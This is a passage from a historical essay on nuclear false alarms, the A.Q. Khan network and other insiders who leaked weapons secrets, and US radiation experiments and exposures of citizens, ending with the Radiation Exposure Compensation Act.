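Petrov had no power to launch missiles, although some popular accounts suggest he did. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, but Petrov believed they would have accepted his word. The public heard the story only in the 1990s, when his former commander described it, and it rests more on the two men's recollections than on documents. The army reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his log that night.

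### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

The alert reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president with his commanders and lets him authorize a launch. By most accounts, Russian officers took about eight minutes to decide that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

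It remains unclear how dangerous the incident was. Some American analysts think Russian commanders had only minutes left to decide whether to retaliate. But a single rocket looked little like a first strike, and the Cold War was over. Russian commentators at the time suspected Yeltsin of exaggerating the alarm to distract people from the war in Chechnya. Without Russia's records, outsiders cannot tell whether he seriously considered a launch or only followed a procedure.

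### The submarine B-59, October 1962

A false alarm can also start with a crew that has lost contact with its government. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The US government had told the Soviet government what the signals meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the submarine.

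Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, gave the best-known account decades later. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. Thinking that war might have begun, Savitsky ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. He decided to surface after talking to the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was also aboard. Orlov's account does not include the vote described in the popular version, in which Arkhipov was the only one of the three men who refused to fire.

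Other submarine commanders from the mission doubted that Savitsky gave the order. In Arkhipov's 1997 account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft fired close to the submarine, and Arkhipov thought a captain who dived at that moment could easily have believed he was at war. The witnesses agree that the crew was under great strain and could have misread what the Americans were doing, but they disagree about how close anyone came to firing.

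### India's missile, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It crossed airspace that passenger aircraft were using, but it carried no warhead and nobody died. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline to warn it.

Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, which implied human error. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles connected to their launch equipment. One of the three officers argued that he had been trained for maintenance, not operations. India had rejected Pakistan's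 request for a joint investigation, so the public cannot judge whether the three deserved the blame or whether the launcher should have been designed to make the mistake impossible.

### Whether luck was necessary

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by the British research institute Chatham House, reviewed thirteen cases of near nuclear use and concluded that individual judgment had several times prevented it, often when people disobeyed their instructions. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote the report, has since argued that governments mistake luck for control. In his view, avoiding disaster required luck in some cases because the safeguards failed or did not exist.

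Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed a longer list of crises and technical incidents in a 2017 article and reached the opposite conclusion. He credits human prudence and effective safeguards for the absence of nuclear war. On this view, the system has worked when officers catch a false alarm, because its designers put people there to catch it.

The American alarms mostly support Tertrais's argument. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors showed no missiles, and officers noticed this within minutes, as the designers had intended. Scott Sagan objects that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension at the time.

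B-59 is better evidence for Pelopidas, at least if Orlov's account is right, because no sensor could have corrected Savitsky, and Arkhipov could have been on another submarine. India's accidental launch also fits Pelopidas's argument. The missile carried no warhead, which was a safeguard, but nothing in the system kept it from hitting an airliner.

How to interpret Petrov's case depends on facts that nobody outside Russia has. He was a safeguard that worked if Soviet rules required the duty officer to weigh a warning and most officers would have done what he did. But if the rules required him to pass the warning on, and another officer would have obeyed them, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. The general staff's records could show what its officers saw and whether they would have waited for radar confirmation.

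Commanders could also run unannounced tests, feeding crews false warnings in calm periods and tense ones and counting how many crews passed them up the chain of command. Consistent rejections would support Tertrais, and results that varied from one officer to the next would support Pelopidas. A full count of false alarms would show how often each safeguard was needed, but even the American record has gaps. NORAD's spokesmen thought that equipment faults produced false messages two or three times a year, though NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980.

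## The A.Q. Khan network and other insiders who passed on weapons secrets

Unlike accidents and false alarms, leaks by insiders are deliberate breaches of control. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for enriching uranium while he worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Historians still dispute whether Pakistan's leaders approved the sales.

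### From Amsterdam to Kahuta

Natural uranium contains very little of the kind that can fuel a bomb. Enrichment increases the share of that kind, for example by spinning uranium gas at high speed in machines called centrifuges. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium too, and in the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up a company called Urenco to produce it.

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did centrifuge research for the Dutch part of the project. *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a press release from the broadcaster VPRO, describes a secret Dutch government report of 1979 on what he could see there. When FDO needed an English translation of some classified manufacturing reports, Khan offered to have his wife do it and took them home. The investigators concluded that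 he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and a few months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. Within a year he was running an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

Khan still needed parts, but he knew who made them. The Washington Post reported in 1979 that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant", according to Mian's *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (2007). One Dutch company delivered thousands of parts to Pakistan in 1976. According to a cable published by the National Security Archive, the Dutch government's public report did not name the company, but a law student in Tilburg did so in a university newspaper and wrote that it had no export licence.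 A court acquitted the company in 1984. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998.

### Why designs, suppliers and know-how were enough

A government that starts from nothing has to find out which centrifuge design works, how to make parts that last and which companies will sell the materials. It spends much of its time on failed attempts. Khan's customers could buy a working design, a list of suppliers and advice from people who had already made those mistakes.

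In *Nuclear Black Markets*, Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress that this help had let Iran skip many steps. He also pointed out that Khan had put designs on computer disks, which lowered the technical barriers for anyone who obtained them. Fitzpatrick had edited a dossier on the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute.

The package did not guarantee a bomb. Iran made its first deal with the network in 1987 and took about twenty years to enrich uranium on a large scale. Fitzpatrick thought Libya might have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up its programme in 2003. That probably overstates the danger, because much of Libya's equipment was still in crates. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Libyan state was too weak to manage such a project. Khan's customers still needed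 engineers who could make the machines work, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product.

### How the network worked

The network began by buying for Pakistan. According to Fitzpatrick's *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), the state authorized and paid for these purchases but gave Khan great freedom in making them. Until at least the late 1990s, Pakistani embassies in Europe sent material home in diplomatic bags. From 1987, Khan and his foreign partners also used many of the same contacts to sell.

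At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan. Nobody fully controlled them, and some arranged deals on their own. Front companies, many of them in Dubai, placed orders or received goods to hide the real buyer from manufacturers and customs officers.

Libya placed the largest order. From 1997 it negotiated for a complete enrichment plant, which was more than Khan could supply from Pakistan. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts, and workshops in Turkey and South Africa made other equipment. The Malaysian company denied wrongdoing. The network also gave Libya a design for a bomb.

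Fitzpatrick told Congress that the network's exports had not broken any laws in some of the countries involved. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control such exports. Three years later Fitzpatrick described the follow-through as feeble.

### How governments broke it up

The Butler review, a 2004 British intelligence inquiry, reported that by the spring of 2000 British analysts had evidence that Khan was supplying at least one foreign customer, probably Libya. British and American agencies kept watching to learn who else was involved. They learned a great deal, but the network had three more years to deliver equipment. George Tenet, who ran the CIA in those years, reportedly described Khan as "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden", according to Albright's congressional testimony, *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007).

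In October 2003 Britain and the United States had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya had already been negotiating secretly with the two governments since March, but the seizure made it much harder to deny having a nuclear weapons programme. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then handed over equipment and documents that linked its nuclear programme to Khan.

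Pakistan dismissed Khan from his post as a government adviser at the end of January 2004. On 4 February he confessed on television, in English, and said the government had not authorized his actions. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

In 2007 Fitzpatrick counted only a handful of Khan's associates who had gone to prison, out of roughly 40 whom governments and journalists had named. Pakistan had prosecuted nobody. Investigators were confident that none of the 40 was still in the business, but Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reported that the IISS had concluded that parts of the supply network remained active. Both can be true, because some suppliers had probably escaped notice.

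### Whether Pakistan's leaders knew

Musharraf's government said that Khan had acted for money and without permission. Some evidence supports this. Khan owned far more property than his salary could explain. Factories outside Pakistan made most of the parts for Libya, so the army may not have known about them, and Pakistan had little to gain from a Libyan bomb. Musharraf had also removed Khan as head of the laboratory in 2001. In *Eating Grass* (2012), Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked on Pakistan's nuclear policy, puts much of the blame on the laboratory's autonomy.

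But the army guarded the Kahuta laboratory, and bulky equipment left the country for Iran and North Korea. The army also had a reason to help North Korea, which sold Pakistan ballistic missiles in the 1990s. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. In 2011 the Washington Post published a letter, apparently written by a North Korean official in 1998, that described payments to two Pakistani generals. Both men denied receiving money, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery.

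In the case of Iran, suspicion falls on individual officers. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who led Pakistan's army from 1988 to 1991, wanted closer military ties with Iran. American officials recalled him warning them in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off aid. Beg has denied approving any transfer.

Scholars disagree about how far the Pakistani state was involved. Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), classes the help to Iran, North Korea and Libya as state assistance. Fitzpatrick places Khan's activities on a spectrum, from official purchases for Pakistan to sales to Libya that he calls almost exclusively private. The spectrum fits the evidence better. Senior officers probably knew about the dealings with North Korea, and some may have known about those with Iran, but there is little sign that the state took part in the sale to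 Libya.

The main witnesses all had reasons to mislead. Khan wanted to clear his name, and Musharraf wanted to protect the army. American officials said in 2004 that they had no evidence against Pakistan's top leaders, but they also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. The records of Khan's interrogation might settle whether those leaders were involved, but Pakistan has not released them, and Khan died in 2021.

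Pakistan failed as a custodian whether or not Khan acted alone. Either the army guarded him for years without stopping him from selling the country's most valuable secrets, or generals approved the sales. Pakistan began to put its nuclear laboratories under tighter military control in 2000, and no comparable sales have come to light since 2004. It did keep buying for itself, and RUSI's *The nuclear black market* cites a European intelligence report that these purchases went beyond ordinary spare parts.

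### The warnings in the Netherlands

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, suspected Khan early. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry inquiry, found that in 1975 he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague. In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that this colleague had access to information for which Veerman himself had needed a security check. He spoke cautiously because the manager was on good terms with Khan. He gave a detailed account only in September 1976, to the parent company's management and an officer of the Dutch security service, nine months after Khan had left.

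In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret material, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO. According to the security service's notes, Veerman said he was told it would be better to burn it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, saying it had too little work. An official whistleblower authority concluded in 2020 that the dismissal was probably connected to his warnings. The year after Veerman died, the interior minister expressed regret in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), but found no evidence that the state itself had harmed him.

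Veerman's memory was not always reliable. He spoke of about thirty interviews with the police and the security service, but the service's files record only three with its officers. It is also unclear whether he named Khan in his first calls, so those calls may not have been enough to stop Khan. The warning of September 1976 came too late to save the designs, but if the authorities had opened an investigation then instead of in 1979, they might have kept Dutch companies from supplying Pakistan.

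The Dutch government then understated the loss, giving parliament a toned-down report in 1980 that did not mention the most advanced centrifuge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history. It published the original, with names removed, in late 2005, 26 years after officials wrote it. The Dutch were also slow to tell Urenco's other owners about the breach. In January 1980 a British MP asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain, and she replied that she had made her concern very clear to the Dutch prime minister (Hansard, 1980).

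### Lubbers's account

Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation for the delay. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* (2005), he says the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975. He described its thinking as "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information". He said Dutch officials held back again in the 1980s for the same reason. According to Rediff (2005), he said the Dutch security service had also asked his ministry not to act in 1975.

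In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. In June 1986 prosecutors decided against a new trial because they considered the events too long ago. The Netherlands declared Khan unwelcome but, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds.

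The justice minister said he knew of no source that supported Lubbers's account. But he could not check the criminal file, because it had disappeared. Krista van Velzen, an opposition member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament, complained about this in a debate there in January 2006. According to Dawn, the judge who had sentenced Khan told reporters that the disappearance made sense to her once she had heard Lubbers. The national archives inspectorate thought officials had probably destroyed the file under routine rules.

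Lubbers was well placed to know what had happened. Van Velzen also told the house that FDO had moved Khan out of his job around 1975, which suggests that someone already suspected him. But no public document confirms Lubbers's account, which he gave thirty years later and which shifted blame from his own government to Washington.

American policy toward Pakistan in the same years is better documented. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the work at Kahuta and resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

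### The Tinner files

Swiss authorities faced a similar conflict between prosecution and intelligence. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had known Khan for decades, worked for the network, as did his sons Urs and Marco. Urs oversaw production at the Malaysian factory. The family also gave information to the CIA, which paid them as much as $10 million, the New York Times reported in 2008. Urs later said he had tipped off the Americans about the cargo on the BBC China.

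German and Swiss police arrested the three men in 2004 and 2005. In November 2007, during the investigation, the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy the files police had seized. President Pascal Couchepin announced this only in May 2008. He said that the files contained detailed plans for nuclear weapons and that these must not reach terrorists or other states.

The government had good reason to lock up files containing a bomb design, but its order also covered papers that prosecutors needed. A parliamentary oversight committee concluded that the government had gone too far and could have stored the material safely. Copies of some documents turned up in 2009. In 2012 a federal court convicted all three Tinners under a shortened procedure, and none had to return to prison.

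### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Khan began as an employee of a private contractor, but insiders also leaked information from the Manhattan Project, a secret military programme with its own counterintelligence officers. At least four people at its Los Alamos laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did the most damage.

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service, MI5, had a report of his politics but gave it little weight because it came from Nazi officials. Britain needed physicists and cleared him for atomic research in 1941. He contacted Soviet intelligence that year. When he moved to the United States at the end of 1943, General Leslie Groves, the commander of the Manhattan Project, relied on British assurances about him.

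Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists there discuss the whole problem because it sped up the work. Fuchs therefore understood the entire plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it.

Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944, aged 18. That autumn he offered information to Soviet agents in New York, because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could check one report against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

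American codebreakers caught both men by deciphering old Soviet cables. They identified Fuchs in 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, because its main evidence was the cables and it wanted to keep the codebreaking secret. The public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, about fifty years after he first passed on secrets.

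### What vetting caught and missed

Security officers had some successes. In 1944 Army agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, meeting a Soviet spy. Hiskey was a reserve officer, so the Army called him up and posted him to the far north. This success came from surveillance after he was hired, not from a background check.

Fuchs's background check turned up the relevant fact, but officials explained it away. MI5 reviewed him again after the war and let him keep his post at Britain's atomic research centre. Even a perfect check could have missed Hall and Khan, because Hall approached the Soviets months after he reached Los Alamos and Khan wrote to Bhutto two years after FDO hired him. Later American insiders had also passed their checks, including Bruce Ivins at the Army's anthrax laboratory and people who took hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA.

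Colleagues can notice changes that a background check misses, but they need a safe way to report them. Veerman noticed what Khan was doing because they worked together, and he lost his job less than two years after he gave his employer the details.

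## Radiation exposure of citizens by the US weapons complex

A government can keep its weapons secure and still harm its own people while making and testing them. From the 1940s onward, the agencies that built the American nuclear arsenal exposed hospital patients, miners, soldiers, Pacific islanders and people living near their plants to radiation, often without telling them. Doctors experimented on people, a plutonium factory deliberately released radioactive gas for a test, and officials accepted fallout and unsafe mines as a consequence of building the arsenal.

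Much of the evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a panel of private citizens whom President Clinton appointed in 1994. According to ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995), the federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body and probably did no physical harm.

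### The plutonium injections

By 1944 workers at Los Alamos were handling plutonium, and their doctors could not tell how much they had absorbed. The doctors could measure plutonium in urine, but to work out how much remained in the body they needed to follow someone who had received a known dose. That August, Robert Oppenheimer authorized work on detecting plutonium in the body. ACHRE reports that he thought biological studies might involve human experiments and wanted those studies "handled elsewhere". Nine days later, Manhattan Project doctors agreed on a research programme that would use both animals and people.

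Between April 1945 and July 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum, researchers injected eighteen people with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. All were hospital patients, and nobody expected the injections to help them. ACHRE found that what they were told varied from hospital to hospital:

- Oak Ridge: the first person to receive plutonium was Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties who was in hospital after a car accident. A doctor who claimed to have given the injection said that nobody had obtained Cade's consent.
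- Rochester: eleven patients received plutonium, most of whom had serious chronic illnesses. All the available evidence suggests that none of them knew about the experiment.
- Chicago: the three patients were apparently dying. One researcher recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients", which wrongly implied that it might be.
- California: by a second-hand account, doctors told patients that the new substance resembled others that had been used to control growth. One of the three patients was Albert Stevens, a house painter. His doctors thought he had stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived for another twenty years.

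The researchers chose many patients who were dying or chronically ill, apparently because plutonium might take ten or twenty years to cause cancer. But some patients lived much longer than expected. ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. The uranium experiment at Rochester was more dangerous in the short term, because it was designed to find the lowest dose that caused detectable damage. The sixth patient reportedly showed such damage.

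The experiments produced information that still helps protect nuclear workers. ACHRE accepted that this was the researchers' aim, but it judged all the injections unethical, except possibly those of polonium, whose subjects had reportedly volunteered. It saw no reason why the other experiments could not also have used volunteers, since people had written to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offering to take part in such research.

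### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

The injections stayed hidden for reasons other than military secrecy. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients, saying it would reveal nothing that the classification rules did not already allow. The AEC took over the project in January 1947, and on 28 February one of its declassification officers refused to release the report. In his reasons, which ACHRE published, he called it "the most dangerous" of the documents he was considering, because its cold scientific tone would affect the public badly and because, without signed papers, it exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit".

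Other officials agreed. In March the head of the AEC's medical division wrote that releasing the report would be unwise, mainly because of the "medical legal aspects" of giving people plutonium. In April Colonel O. G. Haywood extended the policy to any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation*. The declassification office at first applied this policy so strictly that it withheld even records of routine checks on plant workers, according to a May 1947 note that ACHRE cites.

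The AEC also wrote rules to protect future patients. In an April 1947 letter, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that an experiment offer some hope of helping the patient and that two doctors certify the patient's understanding and agreement. In a November letter, he asked for "informed consent in writing". Seventeen of the eighteen plutonium injections took place before the April letter and met neither of its conditions. ACHRE concluded that the AEC kept the injections secret because publishing them would have revealed that they did not meet its own rules.

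The eighteenth patient, Elmer Allen, received his injection in July 1947, three months after Wilson's first letter. Two doctors certified that he had consented, but the injection could not help him, and ACHRE doubts that anyone told him so.

The AEC's summary of the plutonium results became the basis for the industry's safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. When AEC researchers examined two survivors in 1973, they hid the purpose of the tests and told Allen's doctor and the families of dead patients that the work concerned past medical treatment. Officials knew this was false, so it was a cover-up and not just secrecy.

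### The Green Run at Hanford

The Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors and then dissolving it in acid. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a gas whose radioactivity halves every eight days. Hanford therefore usually let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, and used filters called scrubbers to remove an estimated 90% of the remaining iodine.

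After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production by detecting gases from Soviet plants. In trials, however, its aircraft could detect gases from the Hanford plant no more than two miles away. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed on a larger release. They used fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. The fuel would have held about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days.

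The release took place in the early hours of 3 December 1949. According to ACHRE, it included about 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the total for all radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies. The weather was unsuitable for the test, but Jack Healy, one of Hanford's radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The gas hung over the area for several days, and readings on plants were up to 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over the long term. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* (2023) reports contamination as far as Klamath Falls, Oregon.

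The planners did not know the main danger of iodine-131, which scientists worked out shortly afterwards. It settles on pasture, cows pass it into their milk, and it can collect in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, thought the risk had been negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about the danger from milk.

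ACHRE concluded that the Green Run's effects on public health were quite limited, though nobody measured them directly. *An Analysis of the Green Run* (ACHRE, 1994) points out that the official project to reconstruct radiation doses from Hanford did not calculate one for the Green Run. Hanford's routine work put nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air from 1944 to 1947, about eighty times as much as the Green Run.

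Officials had a good military reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union could have used the information to conceal its plants. But they could have warned people about the danger without revealing the purpose. They announced many bomb tests in advance while keeping the designs secret. Hanford's neighbours got no warning, so they had no chance to stay indoors or change what they ate. The benefit of the Green Run is also doubtful, since a 1952 AEC report on ways to detect plutonium plants mentions it only in a list of occasions when a certain instrument was used.

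Hanford had misled its neighbours before. In 1946 security agents introduced one of its biologists to local farmers as an agriculture department specialist checking the health of their animals, when he was actually measuring iodine in the animals' thyroids. He later explained that news of contamination would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", though he also mentioned a possible defence reason. Hanford's motives were also mixed in the 1950s, when it kept quiet about contaminated fish in the Columbia River. Releasing the contamination figures might have embarrassed the plant, but it might also have revealed how much plutonium the plant was making.

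The Green Run became public in February 1986, 36 years after it took place, when activists' requests led the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of Hanford's records. Reporters and residents found the name in those records. Later searches turned up several hundred other secret releases of radiation at weapons sites, according to ACHRE, which found no evidence that officials had made any of them to study the effects on nearby communities.

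### Fallout, mines and the Marshall Islands

The largest exposures were by-products of building and testing weapons. Between 1951 and 1962, the United States set off 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level at the Nevada Test Site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Fallout drifted over farms and towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, whose residents became known as downwinders. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told them that the tests posed no danger. But it gave film manufacturers advance notice of the tests, because fallout had fogged Kodak's film and the company had threatened to sue.

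Sheep ranchers in Utah lost thousands of animals after nuclear tests in Nevada in the spring of 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission denied responsibility, and the ranchers lost their case in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had heard the case ruled that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court reversed him. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published a study of iodine-131 from the Nevada tests. A later estimate based on that study put the number of extra thyroid cancers among Americans at between 11,000 and 212,000, a wide range because few people's doses are known. Most people with thyroid cancer survive it.

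The danger to uranium miners was better understood at the time. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects in closed spaces. Doctors had known since before the war that miners in central Europe who breathed it died of lung cancer. From 1950 the US Public Health Service studied American miners, many of them Navajo. Its researchers measured radon far above levels known to be hazardous, but had agreed not to alarm the miners in exchange for access to the mines.

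Ventilation would have removed much of the radon from the uranium mines. The AEC was the only legal buyer of the ore and could have made ventilation a condition of its contracts, but it held that it had no authority over safety in private mines. According to ACHRE, at least several hundred miners died of lung cancer, and the government neither required ventilation nor adequately warned the men. Their deaths were the clearest case of avoidable harm, because officials knew the cause, had a remedy and had no military secret to protect.

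The worst exposure in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that the United States governed, came from a misjudged hydrogen bomb test. On 1 March 1954 the AEC and the military detonated the bomb, called Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its yield was 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap and other inhabited atolls to the east. Nobody had warned the islanders, and children played in the ash. American ships evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days later. On 11 March the AEC announced that there had been no burns and that everyone was well. Within days many of the islanders had skin burns and were losing their hair.

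American doctors treated the islanders and studied them for decades. In a March 1958 memo, *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese*, Salisbury asked the AEC's head of biology and medicine to agree to delay a book about the islanders' injuries until about August. An adviser thought publishing it during that year's tests might harm "world opinion" of them. The book was due for publication, so its contents were evidently not a military secret.

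Some Marshallese believe the United States exposed them to radiation on purpose, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found no evidence of this. *Righting Past Wrongs*, the government's reply to ACHRE, notes that the committee did not class the exposures of the islanders, the miners or the soldiers at bomb tests as human experiments. This classification affected who could expect redress.

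### How the story came out

Congress had most of the facts about the plutonium injections seven years before the public took notice. In October 1986 the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power sent the energy secretary a staff report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, which described experiments on almost 700 people, including the injections. The report did not name the patients, and the Reagan administration did little about it.

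Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, had learned of the injections in 1987 from a footnote in a report on irradiated animals. The records listed the patients only by code number, so she spent years identifying them from their ages, illnesses and home towns. In November 1993 she published the names and life stories of five of them, including Elmer Allen, who had died in Texas two years earlier. Her articles won a Pulitzer Prize.

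Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, was already planning to release more of her department's Cold War records. According to the American Institute of Physics, press coverage led her to decide that the history of the plutonium experiments should also be public. On 7 December 1993 she disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests and said that the experiments had appalled her. Clinton appointed the advisory committee the next month.

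The committee had fourteen members, thirteen of them experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law. Its chair was Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University. Clinton asked it to investigate experiments and deliberate releases from 1944 to 1974, judge them by ethical standards and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. He also ordered agencies to hand over all relevant documents, including secret ones. The committee held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. Its staff also interviewed nearly 1,900 patients to check whether current protections worked.

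Even with this access, the committee found only fragments of information about most of the experiments, because agencies had lost or destroyed some records and never kept others. The committee therefore studied eight groups of cases in detail. These included research on children, some of whom had received enough radioactive iodine to raise their risk of thyroid cancer to a level that doctors would now reject.

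The committee found that the AEC, the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health had recognized early on that researchers should ask their subjects' permission. But there was little sign that researchers did so, except with healthy volunteers, and doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as subjects without their knowledge. The committee blamed officials and researchers for failing to protect people who could gain nothing from an experiment. It judged them less harshly where the research might have helped the patient.

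The members mostly agreed, but one did not accept the committee's account of what the injected patients had probably been told. Jay Katz, a doctor who taught law at Yale, added a statement arguing that the committee's proposals for protecting today's research subjects did not go far enough.

Clinton accepted the report on 3 October 1995 and apologized to the survivors, their families and the country. He said a government should be judged partly by "how we confront our mistakes, make our apologies, and take action", a line his administration later placed at the start of its formal response. Few people heard him, because a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder the same day. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve of the people who had received injections, $400,000 for each.

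Critics thought the committee had excused too many people. David Egilman, a doctor who had advised victims' families, and his co-authors accused it of a "flight from responsibility" in the title of a 1998 article. Welsome made a similar complaint in her book *The Plutonium Files* (1999). The committee had excused some doctors partly because experimenting on patients without their consent was common at the time. The critics replied that the need for consent was already recognized then. Judges at Nuremberg had made it the first rule of human research in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors, and Wilson's letters of the same year also required it.

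The critics are right about AEC officials, who wrote down the rule and then hid cases in which it was broken. The critics' argument is weaker for ordinary hospital doctors, who may never have seen Wilson's letters. The committee also plainly condemned the injections and held the agencies and the doctors accountable for them.

It recommended compensation in only two cases, though. The first was where officials had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and so kept people from seeking redress. The second was where an experiment had caused physical injury and either offered no benefit or had been passed off by doctors as standard practice. Families could rarely prove either case when the records had disappeared. No official or doctor was prosecuted.

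The committee also warned that under the laws in force in 1995 the government could still conduct secret research on people and repeat something like the Green Run. In 1997 Clinton ordered agencies to tighten the rules for such research.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Downwinders and miners first sought compensation in court. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in ten of the downwinders' 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices, even careless ones. Miners lost for the same reason. Congress then passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in October 1990, which included an apology to the victims.

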